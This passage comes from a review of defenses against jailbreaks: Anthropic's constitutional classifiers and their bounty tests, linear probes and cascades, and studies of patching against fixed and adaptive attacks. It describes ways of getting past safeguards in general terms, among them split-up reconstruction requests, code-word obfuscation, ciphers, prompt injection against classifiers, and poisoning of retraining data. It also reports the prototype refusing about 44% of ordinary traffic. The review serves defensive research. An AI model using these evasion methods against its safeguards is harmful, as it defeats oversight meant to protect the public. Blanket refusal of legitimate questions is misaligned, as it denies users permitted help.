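The automated red-teaming data improved the prototype, but the team left it out of a later version focused on chemical weapons because some of its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and added noise. The method could evidently work without this source of attacks, although the later version still trained on examples rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks.

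HaloGuard 1.0, which the company Astroware AI released in July 2026, separates rules from attacks more cleanly. It is a pair of openly available input classifiers, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, modeled on Anthropic's method. *HaloGuard 1.0* states that its constitution, which has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, is "fixed before any synthetic record is produced". Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. Astroware's program then adds more than 60 patterns of disguise to both harmful and harmless examples, so that the classifier cannot treat a disguise as proof of bad intent.

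The classifier's initial training data came from rules fixed in advance, but Astroware still plans to rely on red teams to find the gaps. It describes a weekly cycle in which outsiders spend four days attacking a system guarded by the classifier, and the company spends three days retraining the classifier on the successful attacks. Astroware has not yet published measurements of how much the classifier improves from one cycle to the next.

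### The prototype test

Anthropic tested its prototype through a bounty program run with HackerOne, which organizes such programs. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Participants spent two months attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was guarded by classifiers built from the same model. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten.

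Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs, calibrated with the participants' own reports, which may overstate their hours. The paper's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of the range.

A language model graded the answers against lists of points that an unguarded model typically included. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the grading required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

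The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. Anthropic explained the system's architecture to them, told them which of their answers had passed, and for most of the program let them revise a report once. But they earned money as soon as an answer reached half the required detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

In the most successful reports, participants mostly either reworded a question until it seemed innocent or asked for very long answers, which gained points through their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mainly exploited the grading and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. This is plausible for the long answers but less reassuring for the reworded questions, because someone who understands the subject might be able to use an answer that doesn't name it.

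One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response. A red team found this error by using the system, and no theory of robust classifiers would have revealed it.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A filter that blocked everything would have passed the bounty test, so the result shows only that strong resistance was possible with a refusal rate too high for any product. Alex Robey, who had developed SmoothLLM and took part in the program, told a reporter for an article in SecurityInfoWatch that the system often refused basic questions about biology and chemistry.

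To measure the value of each layer, the team replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with only its safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate was only 16% against a model with no safety training, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. The results support using layers, though most of the improvement came from the input classifier.

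### The deployable version and its different test

The team then worked on reducing false alarms. It expanded the harmless list, adjusted the thresholds, added training data and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model. A version that covered the prototype's subjects blocked about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and did better than the prototype on the replayed prompts. But those prompts came from people attacking the older system, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the results may not represent how the new version would perform against people attacking it directly.

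The best-known figures come from another version, which covered only chemical weapons.

| | Prototype | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Attacks | 183 active people, who could adapt | 10,000 machine-written attempts, which could not |
| A successful answer | At least half of an unguarded model's score | At least a quarter of the expected topics, including two harmful ones |
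| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate down from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points |

The second system also needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. The increase in refusals, measured on 5,000 conversations, was small enough to be due to chance.

No single version of the system had been shown both to withstand thousands of hours of human attacks and to hardly ever refuse an honest question. The automated set included new attacks from Anthropic's internal red team and some designed to get around classifiers, and the researchers report that no single way of transforming the questions worked on all ten questions. But the set was fixed, so its attacks couldn't be adapted after being blocked. The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds by their performance on the team's jailbreak data, which may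 have made the attacks' success rate look somewhat lower than it would be for new attacks.

Chemists would notice the false alarms more than other users would. In conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked another 3.4% of requests that Claude had not refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of a set of difficult graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

The same test supports the earlier decision to move away from prompted classifiers. The team compared its system with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one given only instructions, one that reasoned before deciding, and one given 32 examples. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more attacks than any of the three, added fewer refusals, and used less computation.

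### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues count 339 participants who passed at least one question, and estimate that this group spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. On February 9, Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, posted that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By February 13, Anthropic had concluded that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. A second was a borderline case, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other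 two had not used one general strategy throughout. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

The most successful strategies included codes, role play, replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. Some coded prompts got through even though the team had specifically trained the input classifier to block them. Yuekang Li, a jailbreak researcher at the University of New South Wales, had predicted on the first day of the demonstration that encrypted text might get through.

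Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the week. It said that in real use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the system when it found a weakness. The company was therefore already planning to keep patching the system in response to attacks after deployment.

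Anthropic promised to use the findings in later versions of the classifiers, to keep reducing their false alarms and computing requirements, and to improve its grader, which had refused to assess about 1% of submissions. It did not say which parts of the classifiers it would change. Anthropic later opened another bounty program for universal jailbreaks to test an updated version before deploying it.

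## How the second constitutional classifiers answered known breaks

In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor to its first constitutional classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues begin their paper with two classes of attack that got past the first design, then describe three successive redesigns and report the compute use, refusal rate and red-team results of each.

### Two ways past the first classifiers

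The first system checked the user's text with one classifier and the model's answer with another. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and has the model reassemble them, so the input classifier never receives the request in one piece. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. Some disguised answers are still recognizable by themselves, but others make sense only alongside the request, and the output classifier checked answers without it.

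Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may receive worse instructions. But the gap between the two results suggests that a different attack could reduce the model's capability less.

The paper credits the discovery only to "additional testing", but government red teams probably had a large part in it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that British and American government testers had split harmful text into innocent-looking components within a wider context. Another of their universal jailbreaks encoded the conversation and led the company to restructure its safeguards. These descriptions closely match the paper's two classes of attack, and its acknowledgements thank both governments' testing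 institutes and FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the system.

### Judging both sides together

An exchange classifier first assesses the prompt by itself, as the old input classifier did. While the model writes its answer, the classifier checks each batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives the example of a code in which "food flavorings" stands for chemical reagents. A paragraph about flavorings looks suspicious only when read with the instruction that set up the code.

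The same arrangement helps against reconstruction attacks, which split a request into pieces that may look harmless in the prompt. The model often reassembles the pieces as it responds, in a form that resembles the ciphers Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block. A classifier that also checks the response as it is generated can therefore catch requests it missed in the prompt.

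The team ran its standard input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, on whole exchanges, with no special training. Because this fix gave the classifier more context, it should also help against codes and disguises that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic's first approach, fine-tuning a model on successful jailbreaks, had not generalized reliably in this way.

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair, because the old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku 3.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a stronger model read the outputs, and the paper includes no test that separates this from the benefit of seeing both sides of the exchange.

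### Two stages to reduce the cost

To reduce computation, the team divided the work between two exchange classifiers. A small first-stage model screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger second-stage model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, so the team could set that stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-team data.

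The first-stage model costs about a third as much to run as the second, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage. If running the second-stage model on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and more than three quarters of that goes on the first stage. In practice the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. However, the newer second-stage model would have been three times cheaper than its predecessor even without a first stage, so most of the saving came from updated models and more efficient software.

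Anthropic's researchers already knew of a weak point in such designs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an attacker could bypass the strong model by getting the weak one to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence.

### A probe inside the guarded model

The final version replaces the first-stage model with a linear probe, which reads activations that Claude produces anyway as it writes. At token t, the probe takes the activations from every layer as one long list of numbers, ψ_t, and calculates

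z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where training sets the weights W and the constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability of harm, which is above one half when z is positive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

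The probe has to classify an exchange while the model is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. The researchers changed the usual training method in two ways to handle this.

The first is smoothing, which averages the last 16 scores during training because a single odd word can produce a high score. With a window of four, for example, scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1 and raise no alarm, while four scores of 3 average 3. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that favors recent tokens, because it then only has to store one number. Windows much longer than 16 made the probe worse, presumably because they dilute short harmful passages.

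The second change concerns harmless openings. Two conversations may begin with the same ordinary chemistry question, and only one may later turn to weapons. Their shared opening is then labeled "harmless" once and "harmful" once in the training data. If every token counts equally, the probe minimizes its loss on the opening by predicting a 0.5 probability of harm, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Such a probe would score many innocent conversations as suspicious from the start, which would force a higher blocking threshold.

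The researchers therefore weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

Here z̄_t is the smoothed score at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens s. The label y and the BCE loss are the same as for the first output classifier.

Suppose the smoothed scores at three points are −4, −4 and 4, meaning the probe scores the opening as harmless and then flags the exchange. The weights are about 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.999. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.02. Equal weights would give 2.7, almost entirely because they penalize the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 4.0, compared with 1.4 under equal weights. The heavier penalty makes sense because one false alarm cuts off everything the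 model would have written next.

The new loss spreads the training signal over all suspicious tokens. Probes trained with it outperformed probes trained with the first output classifier's highest-score method. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, an outside summary of research from January 2026, removing either the smoothing or the weighting roughly triples the attack success rate.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

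The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. It stopped more attacks than the cascade's first-stage model and almost as many as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A combination of the probe and the Haiku classifier did better than either. In the final system, when the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier, and the system decides by a weighted sum of both scores:

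z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

*Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) explains that a group of classifiers outperforms its members if each does better than guessing and they make different errors. If two classifiers each miss one attack in ten independently, only one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if they always miss the same attacks, the second catches nothing that the first missed.

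Cunningham, Wei and colleagues checked this condition by comparing how the classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings did with each other, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons using the same attacks they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. A more serious limitation is that they used a fixed set of attacks. Errors that look independent on old attacks may coincide once somebody designs an attack against both parts, as happened with combined image defenses in 2017.

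Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but an earlier experiment at the company gives some reason to doubt this. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained probes to recognize prompts about biological weapons. When they added innocuous requests about academic formatting to 300 harmful prompts, the probes rated almost all the prompts harmless, because such formatting had mostly accompanied harmless questions in the synthetic training data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is part of the model that the attacker is manipulating.

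The saving in compute is much less doubtful. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier and uses almost no compute itself. On the scale that put the cascade at 0.43, the final system uses about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold reduction the researchers report. The reduction is about fortyfold compared with the single exchange classifier.

Anthropic has since found another way to reuse the guarded model's computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that prompts Claude after each response for a short assessment of the conversation's safety. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for a system that blocks answers, but the assessments include a priority score for human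 review.

### Testing the red-team numbers

Each version went through a bounty program in which participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The 95% intervals in the table below are calculated from the published counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady rate (a Poisson distribution).

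| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
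| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The interval for the final system shows how little a single event can establish. Its upper limit is the expected count λ at which seeing one vulnerability or none would have a probability of only 2.5%:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives about 28 per million, which is higher than the observed rate for the first design.

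All four intervals overlap, but that doesn't prove the systems were equally strong, so it helps to compare them directly. The first design had 13 vulnerabilities and the exchange classifier had 2. Given how many queries each received, a split at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if it were no better than the first design. If the final system had exactly the cascade's observed rate, testers would find at most one vulnerability in nearly half of such tests. The evidence is stronger when we pool the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the first design, a result this favorable would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. The redesign as a whole probably made the system harder to break, but we can't rank the three newer versions from these counts.

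Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because they treat vulnerabilities as independent. A participant who finds one weakness may use it in several reports.

Other conditions also changed from each round to the next. The guarded model changed between the first design and the exchange classifier, and again between the cascade and the final system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that the first change of model mattered little, because the earlier research had found that robustness depended mostly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for the final system, in which the probe reads the guarded model's activations.

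Anthropic changed the bounty terms before participants tested the cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practice on, along with the grading criteria. It also raised the top reward to $35,000, with more pay for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material should help attackers, but lower pay for partial success may lead them to submit fewer attacks that answer six or seven questions. Together, the changes could raise or lower the number of successful attacks submitted.

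Bounty participants found four jailbreaks against the first design that produced answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's, and they reported taking an average of 27 hours to find them. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none against the cascade or the final system, which they spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing.

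According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. The paper gives no comparable expert result for the final system, so that system's clean record comes from the same kind of test that had missed the cascade's universal jailbreaks. Anthropic later announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (October 2026) that it had met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined.

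In the newer paper's own comparison, the final system refused 0.05% of traffic and the first design refused 0.073%, a drop of about a third. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% by comparing 0.05% with the first system's figure of 0.38%, which was the increase in refusals from the chemical-weapons version alone. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade, but it took about an eighth as much compute to run as the cascade.

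### Patches, economies and earlier ideas

The exchange classifier is the only major component that the paper presents as a response to attacks, but the idea behind it was not new. The 2023 theorem by Glukhov and colleagues had shown the weakness of output-only filters, and the classifier in Wang and colleagues' bomb-making project had read requests and answers together. Anthropic's first published system still judged them separately, and Anthropic patched it after attackers exploited the gap.

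The probe grew out of earlier research, not in response to a break. Researchers had used linear probes to study neural networks since 2016, and in 2024 Bricken and colleagues were already interested in classifiers that might fail on different inputs from other defenses. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then tested probes with the explicit aim of saving computation, and suggested adding the first stage's score to the second's.

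By June 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had gone further in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. When a probe was least certain, they sent the case to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination beat either method alone, sometimes even when the language model was weaker than the probe. They also tried a probe that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, an approach that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge is closely related to their own loss. However, McKenzie and colleagues judged each text once, while Anthropic needed a judgment at every token.

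| Component | Immediate reason | Earlier work | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | Reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks | Classifiers that read both sides; the 2023 theorem on output filters | Patch |
| Two-stage cascade | The exchange classifier's cost | OpenAI's two-stage filters, which begin with a check of the topic | Economy |
| Linear probe | The cost of the cascade's first stage | Interpretability research from 2016 onward; Bricken and colleagues; Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Earlier idea, adopted for economy |
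| Smoothing and weighted loss | False alarms and misleading labels in streamed answers | The first output classifier's loss; McKenzie and colleagues | Engineering for a product, with a related precedent |
| Combined score | Measured differences between the errors of the probe and the classifier | Ensemble methods; McKenzie and colleagues | Earlier idea, supported by measurement |

These components drew on earlier ideas about what a model's activations contain and how to combine imperfect classifiers. None of them came from a robustness certificate or from training against a worst-case search.

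Attacks also influenced the parts that did not begin as patches. The team set the cascade's first threshold with internal red-team data and compared loss functions, window lengths and score weights by how many recorded jailbreaks got through. Anthropic says it "iterated on many different approaches" before settling on this design. The paper leaves out most of the discarded versions, so the path from each problem to its solution was probably less direct than it appears in the table.

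## Experiments on whether defenses built from known attacks stop new ones

The attack-and-patch account can explain a strong defense only if each patch stops more than the attack that prompted it. Otherwise a developer would have to see every jailbreak before blocking it. Ordinary filters often miss types of jailbreak they weren't trained on. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Meta's Llama Guard that blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of attacks from three types of jailbreak absent from its training.

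Several teams have measured how far retraining on known attacks closes this gap. Their results range from a 240-fold drop in successful attacks to almost no protection, depending mostly on whether the attacker could respond to the retrained defense.

### Patching from a single example

Peng and colleagues tested their rapid-response proposal by measuring how well a developer could repair a defense using a few attacks that had succeeded against it. They assumed that the developer can recognize a harmful answer only after sending it, perhaps because the check is slow or needs a human reviewer.

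The benchmark contains six published attack strategies. In two, a language model carries out the attack, either by rewriting a request until it works or by gradually steering a conversation toward it. The other four hide the request inside a writing or coding task, tell the model to relax its rules, fill a long prompt with examples of bad behavior, or encode the request.

Every repair begins with what Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads one successful attack, summarizes its strategy and writes imitations that ask for other harmful things, up to 1,000 for each strategy. The researchers compared five ways of using the imitations:

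- fine-tuning the classifier that screens users' prompts
- writing text-matching rules that block similar prompts
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts
- showing the screening classifier the five most similar attacks whenever it judges a prompt
- adding a protective passage to the end of every prompt

The tests of these repairs used GPT-4o and two smaller open models, all screened by Llama Guard 2. Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut successful attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and altered versions by 93.6%. The text-matching rules also did well on attacks of the same kind, but they lost much more of their effectiveness on altered versions than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning barely raised the refusal rate on ordinary ChatGPT queries, partly because the classifier had trained on queries from the same collection.

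The altered versions represent an attacker who modifies a jailbreak that has stopped working. For example, the researchers switched to a different code or kind of writing task, or added more examples of bad behavior. A classifier that had memorized the surface features of an attack would miss many of these. But the researchers chose the alterations themselves, and nobody adjusted them after seeing what the retrained classifier blocked. The training data also contained a similar attack for each altered one. Some altered attacks were closer to the training data than they look, because the misspellings and translated words that distinguish the altered version of one strategy already appear in the ordinary version of another. For the main results, the researchers also did not hold out a whole strategy from training, so the 15-fold figure measures how well a patch covers variations on a known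 attack.

An average reduction also doesn't measure how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time before the patch and 4% afterward, a 15-fold drop. Someone who tries 20 variants, each with an independent 4% chance, still has a 56% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.96²⁰). Peng and colleagues accept that patching suits some threats better than others. It works best when an attacker needs many exchanges to do damage, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests first, because the developer then has time to notice. It works poorly when one harmful answer is enough.

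They also warn that attackers who know how the repair works may find ways to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) confirmed this by corrupting the examples that such a system learns from. The retrained classifier then blocked 98% of harmless requests in a chosen subject.

### How much came from scale

With no imitations, the fine-tuned classifier let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over the original and altered kinds. With 1,000 per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. Using the largest model instead of the smallest to write the imitations reduced the rate by a further 40% or so, though the improvement was not steady across the sizes in between.

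Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first constitutional classifiers. They varied three things separately and measured how many attacks the classifiers caught while holding false alarms below a fixed limit:

- **Classifier size.** They trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same data and settings. Larger classifiers caught more attacks. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also narrowed.
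- **Amount of data.** Classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku improved substantially as the researchers gave them larger portions of the training set.
- **Variety of data.** Adding more kinds of transformation, such as translation, paraphrase and jailbreak styles, generally helped. The researchers ran this comparison on a quarter of the usual amount of data.

The unfamiliar attacks were 5,681 attempts whose jailbreak techniques and text transformations did not appear in the training data, so they are a harder test of generalization than Peng and colleagues' altered versions. But all the attempts concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the training data covered at length.

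The output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. This may be partly because an output classifier does not take the prompt as input, so an unfamiliar disguise on the request makes little difference to it. The result shows that attacks missing from the training data are not necessarily harder to catch.

These experiments support the view that red teams and theorists both deserve less credit, and that the main advance was language models' ability to write huge amounts of varied training data, together with larger classifiers' ability to learn from it. Without those abilities, a written rule or a single jailbreak would have been a much less useful starting point. Anthropic had earlier tried fine-tuning a model directly on successful attacks, and the results generalized unreliably. This view also explains that failure, if those attacks were too few and too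 similar.

But scaling up requires starting material. Peng and colleagues started with a successful attack, while Anthropic started mostly with a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic's transformations also included known jailbreak styles, but the published comparison counts transformations without separating those styles from ordinary translation and paraphrase, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from past attacks.

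All of these measurements also used fixed sets of attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who built the second constitutional classifiers, warn from experience that a team relying only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases. They recommend regular red-teaming by people as well.

### Easier problems that still proved hard

If defenses fail because "harmful" covers too much, a narrower goal should help. Wang and colleagues tested defenses against bomb-making requests, counting an answer as harmful only if it went well beyond Wikipedia and gave enough detail to build a lethal device. People graded the answers, because an automated grader could also have been used as the filter, which would then have scored perfectly by definition.

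Even so, every defense they tried failed against at least one type of attack. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 on different amounts of known jailbreak data, and more data did not bring general resistance. An automated search for strings of tokens that unlock an answer succeeded 100% of the time against the original model, and 97%, 51% and 0% of the time against the three versions, ordered from least attack data to most. The attack they had found by hand succeeded more often against versions trained on more attack data, but this may be chance, because they graded only ten answers for each version.

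Wang and colleagues tested five existing classifiers, all of which handled 321 published jailbreaks well. The strongest, a prompted version of GPT-4o, also caught every explicit answer to the hand-found attack. They attribute this to its more capable underlying model, which agrees with Anthropic's results on classifier size. But a prompt injection aimed at the classifiers got past all five, and GPT-4o did worst. To catch those attacks, it would have had to block every harmless request in a standard test set too. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater capability had created a new weakness, presumably because a model that is better at following instructions is also more likely to follow an attacker's.

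Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) point out in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* that a defense can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it doesn't enforce the definition. To study enforcement alone, they used an unambiguous definition, under which an answer was unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters to avoid one particular word. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided it every time on ordinary questions that invited it. When Kim and colleagues used GCG to append strings of gibberish to the prompts, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

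Next came a patch. The researchers collected ten of these strings and trained the models to resist them. They tested the result in two ways:

1. They made ten new strings against the models as they were before the patch. The patched models resisted these 100% of the time.
2. They ran the search again, this time against the patched models. Resistance fell to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%.

Both tests used strings the models had never seen. The first test alone would have suggested that training on ten attacks generalizes perfectly. The patch did make attacks harder. For one model, the search took 2,300 steps instead of 500, and the string had to be three times as long. For another, the search succeeded only after the researchers removed the formatting that normally surrounds a chat message.

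A filter that rejects any output containing "purple" perfectly enforces a ban on that word, and Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers take output filters more seriously. Real filters lack this advantage because no single word defines harm. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's harm classifier as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions. A constitutional classifier has to learn a definition of harm from examples, so an attacker can look for harmful answers that the definition misses, or for disguises that make the classifier misapply it.

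### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, applied the lesson of Kim's second test to twelve published defenses. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr's team chose an attack to suit each defense, as earlier researchers had done with image classifiers. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

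| Type of defense | Examples tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Special instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on adversarial or harmful examples | Circuit breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

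Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried, in the sense that at least one person in a large group succeeded each time. On a subset where the researchers could compare them with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the human group.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish two ways to train a defense against attacks. Developers can collect attacks first and then train on them, so the attacks stay the same while the defense changes. Or they can search for attacks during training, so each attack targets the current defense. The researchers see their results as repeating the lesson from computer vision that only the second approach brings meaningful robustness. MetaSecAlign, which was trained on attacks prepared beforehand, let through 2% of a benchmark's standard attacks but 96% once the researchers adapted them.

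The twelve defenses did not include constitutional classifiers, and the evidence applies to them only partly. Ten of the twelve were tested against prompt injection, and only circuit breakers and RPO were tested mainly against jailbreaks. The four filters most resemble Anthropic's system, but at least three of them were much smaller models trained on collections of known attacks. No published experiment shows whether a large classifier trained on rule-based data would do better in the same tests. Under Nasr and colleagues' distinction, the first constitutional classifiers still count as defenses trained on attacks prepared beforehand. Anthropic's automated red-teaming wrote new attacks from descriptions of old ones, but the published method does not search for attacks that defeat the current classifier.

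### What each attacker was allowed to do

The results conflict much less once they are arranged by the attacker's freedom to respond.

| Test | What the attacker could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, altered attacks | Use variations chosen in advance | Successful attacks down more than 15-fold |
| Sharma and colleagues, automated test | Use a fixed set of 10,000 attempts | Success down from 86% to 4.4% |
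| Kim and colleagues, first test | Use strings made for the unpatched model | No successes |
| Kim and colleagues, second test | Search again, with full access to the patched model | Success of 91% to 100% |
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype bounty | Revise by hand, with limited feedback and no access to the classifiers' scores | Some questions answered, but no universal jailbreak |
| Nasr and colleagues | Design an attack for each defense, with a large computing budget | Success above 90% for most defenses |

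The two tests by Kim and colleagues are the cleanest comparison because they changed only the target of the search and kept the models and the type of attack the same. In the other comparisons, several conditions differ at once. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search used each filter's confidence score to measure whether it was getting closer. Anthropic's participants saw only whether the system had blocked them and, after submitting a report, which answers had passed.

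The two teams also had different goals. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack requires, so they consider a defense broken even if the attack takes a cluster of processors running for 24 hours. Anthropic wanted to make universal jailbreaks rare and hard to produce. A defense can do that and still fail Nasr and colleagues' test. The bounty system also refused too many ordinary requests to be usable as a product.

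A good patch often stops attacks similar to a known one, especially when a language model has written many variations, but it fails against a capable attacker who studies the patched system and tries again. Developers therefore have to keep repeating the attack-and-patch cycle, and the protection depends on whether they can patch faster than new attacks appear.

### Automating the cycle

Several 2026 projects try to speed up the repairs by automating both the attacks and the retraining. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a controlled test of Nasr and colleagues' distinction. Its attacking program keeps a pool of jailbreak strategies, combines up to three at a time, and revises its choices when an attempt fails. A filter trains on the resulting attacks, and the program then attacks the updated filter.

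The researchers compared versions that trained on the same number of examples with the same computing budget. The measure was the average share of harmful prompts caught across nine public test sets:

| Training method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, the filter they started from | 84.7% |
| Fixed attacks from the finished attacking program | 89.6% |
| New attacks on the current filter, from an unchanging pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
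| New attacks on the current filter, from a pool that keeps evolving | 95.0% |

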